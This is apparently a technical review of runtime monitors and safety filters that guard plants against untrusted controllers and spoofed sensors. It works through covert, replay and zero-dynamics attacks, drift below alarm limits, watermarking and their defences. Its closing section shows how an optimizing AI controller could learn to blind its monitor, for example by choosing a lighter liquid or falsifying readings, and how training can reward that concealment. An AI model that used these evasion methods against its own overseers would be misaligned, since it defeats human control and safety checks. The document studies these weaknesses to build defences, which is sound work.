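The out-of-date monitor failed because the software needs several steps of readings to determine the state, and the result is the state at the start of those steps. A monitor must use the model and the recorded commands to carry each possible state forward to the present before comparing it with the trigger. Without this update, the switch came five steps later. On this plant, a deviation can grow by 48 percent a step, or about sevenfold in five steps. The tank changes more slowly, but under full inflow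 a four-minute-old set of possible levels is 2 m too low, so its highest level would reach 8 m only when the liquid was at 10 m.

Al-Eryani calls the set-valued monitor optimal. If a monitor doesn't act while some consistent state is outside the trigger set, that state may be the true one. But the set-valued monitor can reduce availability (the time the untrusted controller is allowed to run) even when the real state isn't near the boundary, as the nearly empty tank shows. Al-Eryani claims this happens only when the adversary drives the real state near the boundary. In his network, an adversary who controlled the other two channels could produce the same readings while the load stayed harmless, and the monitor would again switch at step 13.

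### How much noise the monitor can tolerate

Noise widens the consistent set, and an adversary can widen it further. Suppose the tank has three gauges, at most one of which is false, and the good ones are accurate to within 0.1 m. A level is then consistent if at least two gauges read within 0.1 m of it. If the true level is 7.0 m, both good gauges read 7.1 m and the false one reads 7.3 m, then 7.2 m is consistent. No false reading can make a higher level consistent, because any consistent level must be within 0.1 m of at least one good reading, which is itself within 0.1 m of the true level. With the trigger at 8 m, the monitor therefore never interrupts the controller while the tank is at 7.8 m or below.

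Al-Eryani's third theorem generalizes this calculation. It has three quantities:

- The noise over the whole window of readings has a total size of at most *v̄*, measured as the square root of the sum of squares.
- The monitor switches when the largest consistent value of the safety quantities *Hx* exceeds τ.
- The controller should run undisturbed whenever the true value is at most τ₀, which is smaller than τ.

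Now take two states that fit the same readings, each with its own set of at most *q* false channels. On the channels outside both sets, the readings that each state predicts lie within *v̄* of the actual ones. The two predictions therefore differ by at most 2*v̄*. Let γ be the weakest trace that a difference of size 1 in the safety quantities can leave after the worst loss of 2*q* channels. A difference of size *D* leaves a trace of at least γ*D*, so

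$$\gamma D \le 2\bar v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D \le \frac{2\bar v}{\gamma}$$

If the true value is at most τ₀, no consistent value exceeds τ₀ + *D*. The monitor stays silent as long as this is no more than τ, which gives the condition

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau-\tau_0}$$

If the condition fails, the adversary can cause a switch while the true value is still below τ₀. In the three-gauge tank, γ is 1 because the one gauge that remains after two are lost still registers any change of level in full. With *v̄* = 0.1 m, the formula gives 0.2 m, as before.

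For his reference network, Al-Eryani sets τ = 0.30 and τ₀ = 0.20 and reports a margin γ of 0.913. The required margin is then 20*v̄*. The condition holds at *v̄* = 0.03, where the required margin is 0.6, and fails at *v̄* = 0.1, where it is 2.0. The limit is about 0.046, which is strict because *v̄* bounds the combined error of all the readings in the window. If the window holds six steps of eight channels, each reading can typically be off by only about 0.007.

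The noise limit also depends heavily on the margin. In Al-Eryani's tests of fitted models, the margin for the loss of two channels was about 0.076, which would lower the noise limit to about 0.004. The derivation also uses the overall size of a deviation, whereas the trigger uses its largest single entry. He finds that converting from one to the other weakens the result by a factor of up to 6.9.

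By the formula, any margin below 2*v̄*/(τ − τ₀) is too small to be useful at the noise level in question, so a designer should treat it as zero. Al-Eryani had used a cut-off of 0.001. As the noise goes to zero, the condition reduces to γ > 0, which is the 2*q* condition for the safety quantities.

### Why safety needs no redundancy

The condition on γ concerns only availability. The monitor is safe because the true state is in the set, so when the monitor is silent, the true value is at most τ. This holds regardless of how many channels the plant has or how much they reveal. In the tank with a single gauge that may be false, every level is consistent with the reading, so the fallback keeps the inlet closed permanently, which prevents overflow but makes the tank useless.

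Safety still depends on other assumptions. If both gauges in the two-gauge tank falsely read 7 m, the set contains only 7 m and the monitor does not act, whatever the true level is. The monitor can also fail to act when it should if the noise exceeds its assumed bound or the model of the plant is wrong. Noise that follows a bell curve has no strict bound, so the true state will occasionally fall outside the set. Al-Eryani's guarantee can then fail as often as the residual test wrongly rejects the true state, and he says that a designer must report that rate.

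The highest level in the set is never below the true level, so the tank no longer needs the spare metre that covered errors in the estimate. The trigger can move up from 8 m to just under 9 m, which partly offsets the lost availability.

### Safety filters that allow for several states

A group including the control theorists Paulo Tabuada and Aaron Ames has applied the same idea to safety filters since 2024. When a possible state is close to danger, a filter can look for the command closest to the untrusted controller's proposal that would be safe in all the possible states, instead of removing the controller.

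In their 2024 paper, Tan and colleagues first give an exact method for computing the consistent set. With *p* channels, of which at most *q* are false, the software treats each possible choice of *p* − *q* channels as accurate in turn. It looks for starting states that fit all of those channels' readings over the window, discards the choice if there are none, and carries the states it finds forward to the present.

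The filter then applies a control barrier function, a measure *h*(*x*) of how far a state is from the limit. Each command must satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_k)$$

for every state in the set, where η is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The distance to the limit may then shrink by at most that fraction in one step. In the tank, *h* is 10 m minus the level. Suppose η is 0.05, the possible levels are 7 m and 9 m, and the valve responds at once. From 7 m the level may rise by 0.15 m in the next minute, and from 9 m by only 0.05 m. The filter therefore limits the rise to 0.05 m, even if the tank is really at 7 m. The controller keeps running, but more slowly.

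Sometimes no command is safe for every state the readings allow. For example, a vehicle in a corridor may be close to the east wall and moving east, or close to the west wall and moving west. It needs a push to the west in the first case and to the east in the second. Tan and colleagues prove that a suitable command exists if every choice of *p* − *q* channels reveals the safety quantities directly and if the commands can move each of those quantities independently. The corridor violates the second condition, because any push away from one wall is a push towards the other. Any plant that has to stay inside a box also violates it, including the vehicle in their own simulation. For such plants, the guarantee holds only if a suitable command happens to exist at each step.

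Later work does not close this gap. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the method to nonlinear plants. If the model is exact and the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable, only one state fits the readings, and a safe command always exists. If the plant is only *q*-sparse observable, they have to assume that a safe command exists. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, command their drone to stop moving whenever the filter finds no solution. Hovering is a reasonable fallback for a drone inside a fence, but some plants have no equivalent.

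### The cost of computing the set

The recipe for the consistent set is slow because the number of ways to choose which sensors are false grows combinatorially. If three of eight sensors are false, there are 56 choices to check at every step, and if ten of 40 are false, there are more than 800 million.

Tan and colleagues reduce the work by treating each of the plant's modes separately. Each sensor that registers a mode gives a value for it, and the software counts how many sensors support each value. In their closed-loop simulation, nine of the eleven sensors registered each mode, and five of the eleven were false. At least four sensors therefore always supported the true value, so the software could discard any value supported by fewer. The five false sensors could provide four supporting readings for only one false value, which left at most two values per mode.

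The software must still check which combinations of these values could belong to a single state. Four modes with two values each give at most 16 combinations, but 30 modes would give about a billion. A shortcut skips this check and, for each safety limit, adds up the worst value of every mode, whether or not the combination is possible. This may overstate the danger but never understates it. In the simulation, the filter with the shortcut kept a larger distance from the limits than the exact version and changed the commands somewhat more. Both kept the plant safe, while the unfiltered commands drove it out of the safe set.

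The simulated plant had a separate actuator for every state variable, which made it an easy case. The authors chose this setup for their runtime tests so that a safe command would always exist. The comparison also left out measurement noise.

### Simulated vehicles and a drone in flight

The 2024 simulation used the vehicle with paired position and velocity sensors from the speed-limit example. Three of its eight sensors gave false readings consistent with the same fake starting state. The software found four possible states, including the true one, and could not rule any of them out. The filter kept both the real trajectory and the adversary's fake one inside the permitted square, and changed the controller's commands only when necessary.

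The nonlinear version controls a simulated vehicle that steers like a unicycle. Five sensors measure its two coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. Any three of them determine the state, except when the vehicle stands still or moves exactly along one of the axes. When the two coordinate sensors gave false readings, a remote controller steered the vehicle along a path that looked safe, but the vehicle actually left its permitted band. With the filter, which used all five sensors, the vehicle stayed inside the band.

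To account for noise, Tan, Sundar and colleagues replace each possible state with a small region around it. Their secure filter adds a matching buffer, which is larger when there is more noise or when the sensors determine the state more weakly. They tested the filter in flight on a quadrotor that followed a circuit just inside the edge of a square. The attacks altered one of two feeds for a single position coordinate by holding it constant, adding random noise, scaling it down or shifting it. An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square under every attack except the random noise. Each time the drone left, it returned after the researchers switched on the secure filter.

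The shifted feed is the most informative case, because a constant offset in position fits the drone's equations of motion and the filter cannot rule it out. The attack shifted the feed to the right by a quarter of the square's width. To keep both possible positions inside the square, the filter had to keep the real drone out of the right-hand quarter, and the recorded path did keep a wider margin on that side. The false feed no longer endangered the drone, but it reduced the space the drone could use.

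These flights are weaker evidence than they may seem. The second feed was an exact copy of the first, so the researchers did not test how the filter handles ordinary disagreements between independent sensors. They also turned on the secure filter only after the attack had started, so the flights show that it can bring a drone back, but not that it prevents the drone from leaving, as the theorem guarantees. The attack also left intact the estimates inside the flight controller, which the drone relied on to carry out its commands, including the command to stop.

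### When every channel may be false

All these methods need a limit on the number of false channels. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) drop that limit and assume instead that the attacker wants to avoid the residual alarm. The attacker can then replace every reading, as long as no residual exceeds the alarm threshold.

Normally the residual pulls the estimate back towards the true state. Under this attack it doesn't, because the attacker chooses the residual. The error then comes from uncorrected disturbances and from the false residuals themselves. In the paper's example, disturbances of at most 0.5 can cause an error of up to 4.99, and residuals at the threshold of 1.72 can add 14.38. The worst-case error is therefore about 19.37, compared with 1.22 in normal operation.

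In simulation, an attack biased the state estimate of a safety filter whose buffer allowed for an error of 1.22, and the plant settled in an unsafe state. When the buffer allowed for an error of 19.37, the plant stayed safe. This is the same strategy as set-valued monitoring, since the filter guards against every state the plant might be in, given the estimate. But a buffer 16 times as large can make a plant much less useful.

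The designer can reduce the error an attacker can cause in two ways. One is to lower the alarm threshold, which limits what the attacker can do undetected but causes more false alarms. In tests on 1,000 random systems, lowering the threshold by a quarter often added few false alarms. The other is to choose an observer gain that relies less on the readings, which increases the error in normal operation. Neither is enough in every case. In the example, even a threshold of zero would leave an error of up to 4.99, because the disturbances would go uncorrected.

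The method also requires a plant in which errors die out by themselves. The tank does not meet this requirement because its level does not drift back to any particular value. An error in the estimate therefore persists, and an attacker who controls every gauge can make it as large as they like, given enough time.

### What a forced fallback costs

A set-valued monitor prevents the adversary from hiding danger, but the adversary can still force a switch to the fallback. Al-Eryani describes this as exchanging an undetectable safety failure for a "bounded and observable availability cost". The loss of availability is observable, since anyone can see that the inlet has closed, but whether it is bounded depends on the fallback. His simulations record when each monitor switched, but they don't quantify the loss from time spent in fallback.

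In the tank, a forced switch could last indefinitely. As long as one gauge keeps reading 11 m, the set of possible levels includes a dangerous one, so the monitor does not return control. Someone has to climb up and measure the level by hand, which amounts to adding a trusted channel. The attack is a nuisance if that takes ten minutes, but it could stop production for days at an unattended site.

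Frequent interruptions can also undermine safety. The F-16 pilot's warning was about false pull-ups caused by accidental errors, but an adversary could cause them deliberately. If the operators respond by disabling the monitor or raising its trigger threshold, the adversary can again hide danger.

An adversary may benefit from triggering the fallback. Designers verify that the fallback keeps one plant safe, but their model may leave out its effects elsewhere. If closing the tank's inlet raises the pressure in a pipe upstream, anyone who can falsify one gauge can raise that pressure whenever they choose. An untrusted controller loses control of the plant when it triggers the fallback, so it has less reason to do so than an outside saboteur, unless the fallback's action serves its goals.

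Finally, the fallback can handle only a limited load. Al-Eryani tested this in a separate simulation in which the adversary falsified nothing and only added real load to one cell. The fallback kept the network safe with up to two extra sessions per control period but not with five, even though the monitor had switched correctly. An adversary who can both load the plant and force the switch could wait to force it until the fallback can no longer keep the plant safe.

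## Theory: a controller that steers the plant and also shapes the readings

Unlike an intruder who has taken over a few gauges, an untrusted controller decides how the plant moves. If it can also alter the readings, and knows how its commands will affect them, it can subtract that effect and make the plant look undisturbed. Counting false channels doesn't help when all of them may be false, so the monitor needs evidence besides the readings. In a Simplex system it can use the controller's commands, which all pass through the monitor on the way to the plant.

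### Covert, replay and zero-dynamics attacks

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) described what control engineers now call a covert attack. An intruder on the network between a legitimate controller and its plant can read and alter both the commands and the sensor readings. Suppose the controller is holding the tank's level at 7 m. The intruder opens the inlet further, so that the level rises by 0.3 m a minute, and subtracts the total rise from every gauge reading. After ten minutes the level is 10 m, but the controller still receives a reading of 7 m from every gauge.

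In the linear model, let ζ be what the intruder adds to the command and *s* the part of the state that results from it:

$$s_{k+1} = A s_k + B\zeta_k, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The intruder computes *s* in its own software and subtracts *Cs* from the readings. If *x*ⁿ is the course the plant would otherwise have taken, the monitor receives

$$y_k = C(x^{n}_k + s_k) + v_k - C s_k = C x^{n}_k + v_k$$

These are the readings of an undisturbed plant, so the attack adds nothing to the residual. The intruder doesn't need to know the tank's level, because in a linear plant the effects of different commands add up. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives a short proof along these lines.

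Smith tested the idea on a simulation of two irrigation canals with a sluice gate at the head of each. The intruder held the first canal 0.1 m below its target level, even after the controller raised the target from 0.64 m to 0.94 m. The controller's measurements differed from those of an attack-free run by at most 0.03 m, for about ten minutes after the attack began. Smith expected ordinary noise to hide a difference of that size.

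Sources disagree about how much the intruder has to know. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, list covert attacks as requiring full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm. Smith's derivation uses only a model of the plant, and he expects an imperfect model to be good enough if its error is within what the controller was built to tolerate. An imperfect model does leave a trace in the readings that reach the controller. The trace was small in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), where the attacker used a linear model of a car's steering. An intruder can build the model from intercepted data instead of stolen design documents, as in *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (de Sá, Carmo and Machado, 2016) and *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*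 (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026).

A replay attack doesn't need a model of the plant to produce false readings. The attacker records the gauges while the plant is steady and plays the recording back later while something else disturbs the plant, as the Stuxnet malware did in one of its modes. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) points out that covert and replay attacks both leave the received readings looking normal, so no analysis of the readings alone can reveal them. That holds if the attacker controls every gauge. Teixeira and colleagues note that an attacker who controls only some gauges may have to know the plant well enough to choose a disturbance that the others don't register.

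It is even possible to hide a movement without falsifying any reading. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker alters only the commands, in a pattern whose effects cancel at every sensor:

$$\zeta_k = \nu^k g, \qquad s_k = \nu^k s_0, \qquad C s_0 = 0$$

ν is called a zero of the plant, and each zero has its own vectors *g* and *s*₀. If ν is between −1 and 1, the hidden movement dies away and does little harm. If ν is 1.1, the movement doubles about every seven steps. The zeros of the steering system in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* were stable, so this attack could not destabilize the car. The cancellation is slightly imperfect at the start, because the plant begins at *s* = 0 rather than *s*₀.

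### What the command record adds

All these attacks exploit a difference between the commands the detector receives and the inputs that reach the plant. In the framework of Teixeira and colleagues, the detector sits beside the controller, so it receives the controller's commands but not what an intruder adds to them on the way to the plant.

A Simplex monitor is better placed because the suspected component is the controller itself, and the monitor receives its full command. The observer's prediction therefore includes the effect of ζ. If the controller commands an extra 0.3 m of inflow when the tank is at 7.0 m, the observer predicts 7.3 m. A gauge reading of 7.0 m, whether replayed or computed, then leaves a residual of −0.3 m, twice the size of the 0.15 m alarm limit used earlier. A zero-dynamics attack fails for a similar reason. The plant is observable, so true readings and a complete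 record of the commands determine the state, including the part that the sensors don't register directly.

Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues (2018), in *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability*, call an attack perfectly undetectable if it leaves all the readings exactly as they would have been without it. They show that such an attack must tamper with at least one actuator. If the adversary falsifies only readings, a monitor with an exact model can calculate the correct ones from the starting state and the recorded commands.

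The argument holds only if the starting state is known. Otherwise, false readings can match those from a plant that started in a different state and received the same commands, as in Al-Eryani's impossibility proof.

In the two-gauge tank, this can settle a conflict between the gauges. Suppose someone measured the level by hand at 6 m, and the commands recorded since then could not have raised it above 8 m. If the gauges now read 7 m and 11 m, the second is false. Since at most one gauge is false, the level is 7 m and the controller can keep running. The record serves as a third gauge here, but it would not help with readings of 6.5 m and 7.5 m, since both are below 8 m.

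### How long the record lasts

Unmeasured disturbances gradually weaken this protection. For example, suppose a monitor uses no gauge readings and estimates the level by starting from a hand measurement of 6 m and adding up the valve settings, which in this case exactly balance the outflow. Because the pressure in the supply pipe varies, the inlet may add up to 0.1 m a minute more than the settings imply.

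After *k* minutes, the level is somewhere between 6 m and 6 + 0.1*k* m. The upper end of that range reaches the 8 m trigger after 20 minutes, and the monitor then has to hand over to the fallback, even if every gauge still correctly reads 6 m. If the controller had meanwhile raised the level by 1 m with recorded commands, the monitor would have had to hand over after 10 minutes.

This protection is still useful. The controller cannot hide anything it did through the valve, and one trusted measurement every 20 minutes is enough to keep the plant running. The trusted channel can therefore be slow or intermittent, which may make it much cheaper than a trusted gauge that reports every minute.

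Three things weaken the defence, and an unstable plant is the most severe. If each step adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 and earlier errors grow by 48 percent a step, as they can in Al-Eryani's network, the uncertainty reaches

$$0.1\,(1 + 1.48 + \dots + 1.48^{5}) \approx 2$$

after only six steps, and more than 500 after twenty. A stable plant behaves in the opposite way. If errors shrink by a tenth each step, the same disturbances can never add up to more than 1, and the monitor could run indefinitely on the command record if its safety margin covered that much.

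*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy for unstable plants that would also help here. A second controller, located at the plant and out of reach of the network, stabilizes the plant by itself, while the main controller adds its own commands. The second controller needs sensors that the adversary cannot falsify, so this is another way to use trusted channels.

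A poor model also makes the record unreliable sooner. If the inlet lets through 10 percent more than its setting implies, a controller that runs 0.4 m a minute through the tank adds 0.04 m a minute that the record omits, or 1 m in 25 minutes. This error is worse than a random disturbance because it grows with the flow, which the controller sets. Anand and colleagues review designs that restrict an actuator's range to limit what an attacker can reach. A tighter limit on the inlet would slow the build-up in the tank, but it would also reduce the throughput that the owners bought the controller for.

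The last weakness is an actuation path that the record doesn't cover. Smith's analysis covers an intruder who connects a second actuator in parallel with the first. Teixeira and colleagues mention an experiment on an irrigation system in which the attacker pumped water out of a canal and corrupted the level measurements to match. An untrusted controller might have such a path without its own pump, for example if it can ask another program to open a valve upstream. The record also contains what the controller ordered, which is not always what the equipment did. A valve that sticks at 60 percent open will pass the wrong amount of water even if the monitor logs the ordered settings correctly.

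Milošević and colleagues use this to score each actuator by the smallest number of sensors and actuators that an adversary must control to use it without leaving any trace. Adding a sensor never lowers this number, but adding an actuator can, so a spare pump that makes a plant more reliable may also make it easier to attack undetected. The score is sensitive to small details of the model. In their two-variable example, a protected sensor detects any use of the actuator when a coupling is 0.01, but if the coupling is exactly zero, the adversary needs to control only the actuator. With real noise, a coupling of 0.01 might not be much better than none.

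### Drift below the alarm limit

A monitor that receives the controller's commands is still vulnerable if it adjusts its estimate toward the gauge readings, as an ordinary observer does at every step. Suppose the tank's observer has a gain of 0.2 and the alarm limit is 0.1 m. A false reading 0.1 m below the prediction causes no alarm, but it lowers the estimate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 m.

Suppose the controller raises the level by 0.02 m a minute, starting from 8 m. In the first minute the observer predicts 8.02 m. The gauge reads 7.92 m, so the residual is −0.10 m and the new estimate is 8.00 m. The same happens every minute after that. After 100 minutes the tank is at 10 m, the estimate is still 8.00 m and the alarm has not sounded. The observer had the right commands the whole time, but the false readings cancelled their effect on the estimate.

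A monitor can look for this by adding up the corrections. Over the 100 minutes they come to −2 m, as if that much liquid had left the tank unnoticed. The total exposes the attack if liquid can leave only through the metered outlet, but not if an unmeasured leak could account for 0.02 m a minute. Slow drift is hardest to rule out when the plant's own behaviour is poorly understood.

The cumulative-sum test, which Anand and colleagues list with several related tests, is a standard alarm in control engineering for persistent small residuals. It subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and adds up the remainders, so a long run of moderate residuals triggers it. The test slows the attacker but doesn't stop them. With an allowance of 0.02 m, residuals of −0.02 m never accumulate, and the estimate can still drift by 0.004 m a minute. A drift of 2 m then takes more than eight hours, which leaves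 time for many hand measurements. A smaller allowance would slow the drift further but cause more false alarms.

### The fastest drift against a safety filter

Most plants have several state variables, and the false readings that do most damage may not be obvious. In *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira work out how fast an adversary can inflate the safety margin that a filter perceives. As before, the function *h* measures how far a state is from the limit. If the adversary can set all the readings and keeps the residual within the alarm limit δ, the estimated margin can change at a rate of up to

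$$\frac{d}{dt}\,h(\hat{x}) = \nabla h(\hat{x})^{\mathsf T} f(\hat{x},u) + \delta\,\bigl\|L^{\mathsf T}\nabla h(\hat{x})\bigr\|_*$$

The first term is the change the model predicts from the command, where *f* describes the plant's motion. The second is the most that false readings can add, where ∇*h* is the direction in which the margin grows fastest and *L* is the observer gain. The star marks the dual norm, which is the same norm when distance is measured in a straight line. In the tank, *h* falls by 1 m for each metre the level rises, so the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 m a minute, as in the example.

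A designer can therefore calculate from known quantities how quickly an adversary could mislead a particular filter. However, the formula gives the maximum at each instant, not over a whole attack. An adversary who planned ahead might accept slower growth now to gain more later, a possibility the paper leaves to future work.

The paper assumes that the adversary knows the observer gain, the alarm limit and the current state estimate, and can calculate the perceived margin from that estimate. The adversary doesn't need a model of the plant if it can read the estimate directly. This is a lot for an outside intruder to obtain, but an untrusted controller often receives the state estimate as its normal input. The paper also stops once the filter would accept unsafe commands, and treats sending them as a second step for the attacker. An untrusted controller can take that step without breaking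 into anything.

The simulation uses an object that moves along a line, must not pass a certain point and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit. The margin follows the same rule as for the car and the wall, *h* = 2*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the point and *v* is the speed. The object starts at rest 1.75 units away, and the controller commands full acceleration towards the point for three seconds. A filter with the true state would brake in time. Under the attack, the estimate stayed inside the safe set while the real object passed the point. The object left the safe set sooner when both position and speed came from sensors than when only position did, because the adversary had a second reading to falsify. False readings of the same size but in random directions did not deactivate the filter.

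That last result suggests a defence, because the harmful residuals all push the estimate in the direction that looks safer. The proposed detector scores each residual from −1 to 1 by how strongly it pushes the estimate that way, then averages the scores over a short window. Ordinary noise pushes both ways, so its scores should average out near zero. In the simulation, the attack scored 1 throughout, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 and a quarter-second window would have caught it after about 0.2 seconds.

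The attack in this test was not designed to avoid the new detector. An adversary who knew about it could keep the average score just below 0.9 and lose only a tenth of the drift, which in the tank means 0.018 m a minute instead of 0.020 m. Only a much lower threshold would make a difference, but then a small permanent model error in the same direction could set off the alarm. The idea still improves on an ordinary alarm because a monitor meant to catch hidden danger can concentrate on errors in one direction.

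### Secret signals in the commands

The defences described so far wait for a discrepancy to appear. A monitor can also disturb the plant on purpose and check that the readings respond. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this method, called physical watermarking, against replay attacks. The monitor adds a small random signal to the commands and keeps the sequence secret. It can then recognise a recording because the recording contains the plant's response to an old sequence instead of the current one.

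In the tank example, the monitor could secretly raise or lower the inflow at random each minute, enough to change the level by 0.05 m. It then subtracts the effect of the controller's command from the readings and checks whether the remaining change follows its secret adjustments. The change in the direction of the adjustment averages 0.05 m for true readings and zero for replayed ones. If the gauge noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m and nothing else disturbs the level, 18 minutes of readings separate the two cases by three standard deviations.

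The watermark makes the flow less steady and adds wear on the valve. A smaller signal disturbs the plant less but takes longer to detect. At 0.02 m, the same test needs almost two hours. A controller could do a great deal of damage in that time while replaying a recording, so the watermark would have to be used with the command record, which reveals large recorded movements at once.

Watermarking does not expose Smith's covert attack, and he states that probing signals in general cannot. The intruder subtracts only the effect of its own commands from the true readings, so the plant's response to the secret watermark signal remains in them. Watermarking also fails to expose a controller that raises foam under a gauge, because the foam shifts the reading but the level underneath still moves with the watermark.

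The controller can pass the test without seeing the secret sequence if it can read the true level before the monitor receives a reading. It can subtract the effect of its own command from the true level, which leaves the response to the watermark plus some noise, and copy this into its false reading. Keeping the random numbers secure is therefore not enough, and the test is useful mainly against a controller that must produce its false readings without access to the live gauge.

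### Coded readings and deliberate changes to the plant

Another approach is to disguise the readings in transit. Anand and colleagues describe multiplicative watermarking, in which a filter at the sensor transforms each reading and a matching filter at the other end reverses the transformation. A simple version would multiply the level by a secret factor of 1.25 and divide by it on arrival. If the true level has risen by 2 m and an intruder subtracts 2 m from the coded signal, this lowers the decoded reading by only 1.6 m, and the remaining 0.4 m shows up in the residual.

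This can expose a covert attack, whereas adding a signal to the commands cannot. As long as the two filters stay synchronized, they cancel out, so the estimate in normal operation is as good as before. Encryption would protect the readings more thoroughly, but Anand and colleagues warn that it can add delays and rounding errors, which a fast control loop may not tolerate.

Anyone who has both the coded and decoded versions of a reading can easily break a fixed code. A controller that receives a decoded level of 7 m and can also read the coded value of 8.75 on the data bus can calculate the factor. More complicated filters, which mix in earlier readings, take longer to work out, and some designs switch between filters so that an attacker doesn't have time to work out the current one. Keeping the controller off the bus altogether would be simpler, and the coding would then mostly guard against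 other intruders. Like authentication, a code does not help if the gauge itself is made to give a false reading.

The monitor can also change the plant so that the attacker's model is out of date. Researchers call this a moving-target defence and have proposed it for power grids, among other systems. For example, the monitor could open a connection to a side tank at unpredictable times, increasing the surface area by a quarter. An inflow that used to raise the level by 0.30 m a minute would then raise it by 0.24 m. Readings faked with the old model would be wrong by 0.06 m after one minute and by 0.6 m after ten.

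Such changes can expose attacks that depend on an accurate model, including covert attacks and zero-dynamics attacks through unrecorded inputs. They are also the most expensive of these tests, because the plant needs extra equipment and spends part of its time in a configuration that operators would not otherwise choose for production. Each configuration also has its own recoverable set, so engineers have to verify the fallback in every configuration and during the transitions between them.

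A controller with access to the live gauge can learn the new behaviour from the same readings the monitor uses to check for it. In the tank, the difference between 0.30 and 0.24 m a minute would stand out from the noise within a few minutes. The side tank would have to open and close at least that often to keep the controller's model wrong. Even then, a controller that had stored both configurations would only need to identify the current one.

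## Theory: what changes when the controller is an optimizing agent

Optimization also distinguishes an untrusted controller from an outside intruder. Training has adjusted the controller to earn a high score, or the controller searches for high-scoring commands while it runs. Such a controller may exceed the limits that the theorems place on an attacker. It may also have a reason to falsify readings, even if nobody meant to give it one.

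### Which assumptions about the attacker still hold

Impossibility results carry over to an optimizing controller better than guarantees do. If one attack defeats every monitor of a certain kind, an adversary with more abilities can still carry out that attack. A guarantee covers only adversaries within its stated limits, so it no longer applies when a controller exceeds them.

| Result | More than *q* false channels | The false channels change | A "trusted" channel is not | The controller knows the plant and the monitor |
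|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility without 2*q*-sparse observability | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Guarantee with 2*q*-sparse observability | fails | needs the one-step condition | holds | holds |
| Safety of the set-valued monitor | fails | holds if the set allows for changes | holds | holds |
| Confinement threshold | holds if all are untrusted | holds if all are untrusted | may fail | holds |
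| Error bound of Stafström and colleagues | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Command record from a known start | holds | holds | may fail | holds |
| Measured detection rates | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |

A limit of *q* false channels makes sense when an attacker has to break into each channel separately. But a controller can disturb many channels at once through the plant. Suppose all of a tank's gauges calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom, and the controller can choose between supplies of liquid with different densities. If the liquid is 20 percent lighter than the gauges are calibrated for, a level of 10 m reads as 8 m on every gauge. Because the readings agree, the monitor leaves the controller in charge even when 10 m is the tank's safety limit. A float would reveal the error because it follows the surface, but more pressure gauges would only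 repeat it. Engineers choosing *q* therefore have to count how many gauges a single cause can disturb.

The theorems also assume that the same channels stay false, which Al-Eryani calls "load bearing rather than cosmetic". A longer window of readings normally helps an estimator, but if a different one of eight gauges is false each minute, an eight-minute window may contain false readings from all eight.

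The confinement threshold depends on knowing which channels the controller cannot influence. Engineers identify these channels by ruling out the routes of influence they can think of, but an optimizing controller may find others. If a single trusted gauge determines the level, one mistake about that gauge removes the guarantee. Three trusted gauges that work on different principles tolerate one such mistake. In general, the trusted channels tolerate *r* mistakes if they are 2*r*-sparse observable by themselves.

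Limited knowledge of the plant matters less, since the theorems already assume the adversary has an exact model. A well-informed controller only removes the practical obstacle of model error, which at 1 percent usually revealed the attack in Al-Eryani's trials. A controller that learns by trial and error doesn't even need an explicit model, because training reinforces whatever commands earned more reward.

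The theorems also cover attacks chosen with full knowledge of the monitor, but test results do not. Al-Eryani cites a detector of poisoned network data with detection rates between 62 and 99 percent, depending on how strongly the attacker amplified the false values. Training that penalizes a controller for being detected would push it towards the weakest amplification that still works. Engineers can cause the same adaptation by hand if they discard every controller that sets off an alarm, because this selects for safe controllers but also for controllers whose unsafe behaviour the alarm misses.

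### How an incentive can arise without intent

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and the controller earns 1 a step while it is in charge and 0.4 a step while the fallback is. With accurate readings the monitor switches at step 40, so the total is

$$40 \times 1 + 60 \times 0.4 = 64$$

If the monitor never switches, the total is 100. False readings that prevent the switch therefore add 36, and penalties remove this gain only if their expected value exceeds 36. If operators discover one case in ten, the penalty for each discovered case must exceed 360.

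Hiding danger increases the controller's total reward only if the plant keeps running past step 64, which a wide safety margin makes more likely. If the tank overflows at step 60 and the run ends there, the controller earns only 60, less than it would have earned with the switch. A controller that discounts future reward by 10 percent a step would value the gain at about 6 when the switch is due, because most of the extra reward comes much later. Because penalties apply only when someone discovers the falsification, heavier penalties make concealment more valuable. Discovery should therefore rest on evidence that the controller can't influence.

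The controller can learn to blind its monitor without representing the monitor or planning a deception. Suppose that during training it tries different supplies at random. In runs with the lighter liquid, the monitor switches later or not at all, so these runs score higher, and training makes the controller choose that liquid more often. An engineer who read its logs might notice only that it usually chose one supplier.

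Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, also define incentives without reference to intent. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They look for such goals with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from each decision to the quantities it affects and on to the reward. One chain of arrows for the tank is:

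choice of supply → density → gauge readings → state estimate → switch → reward

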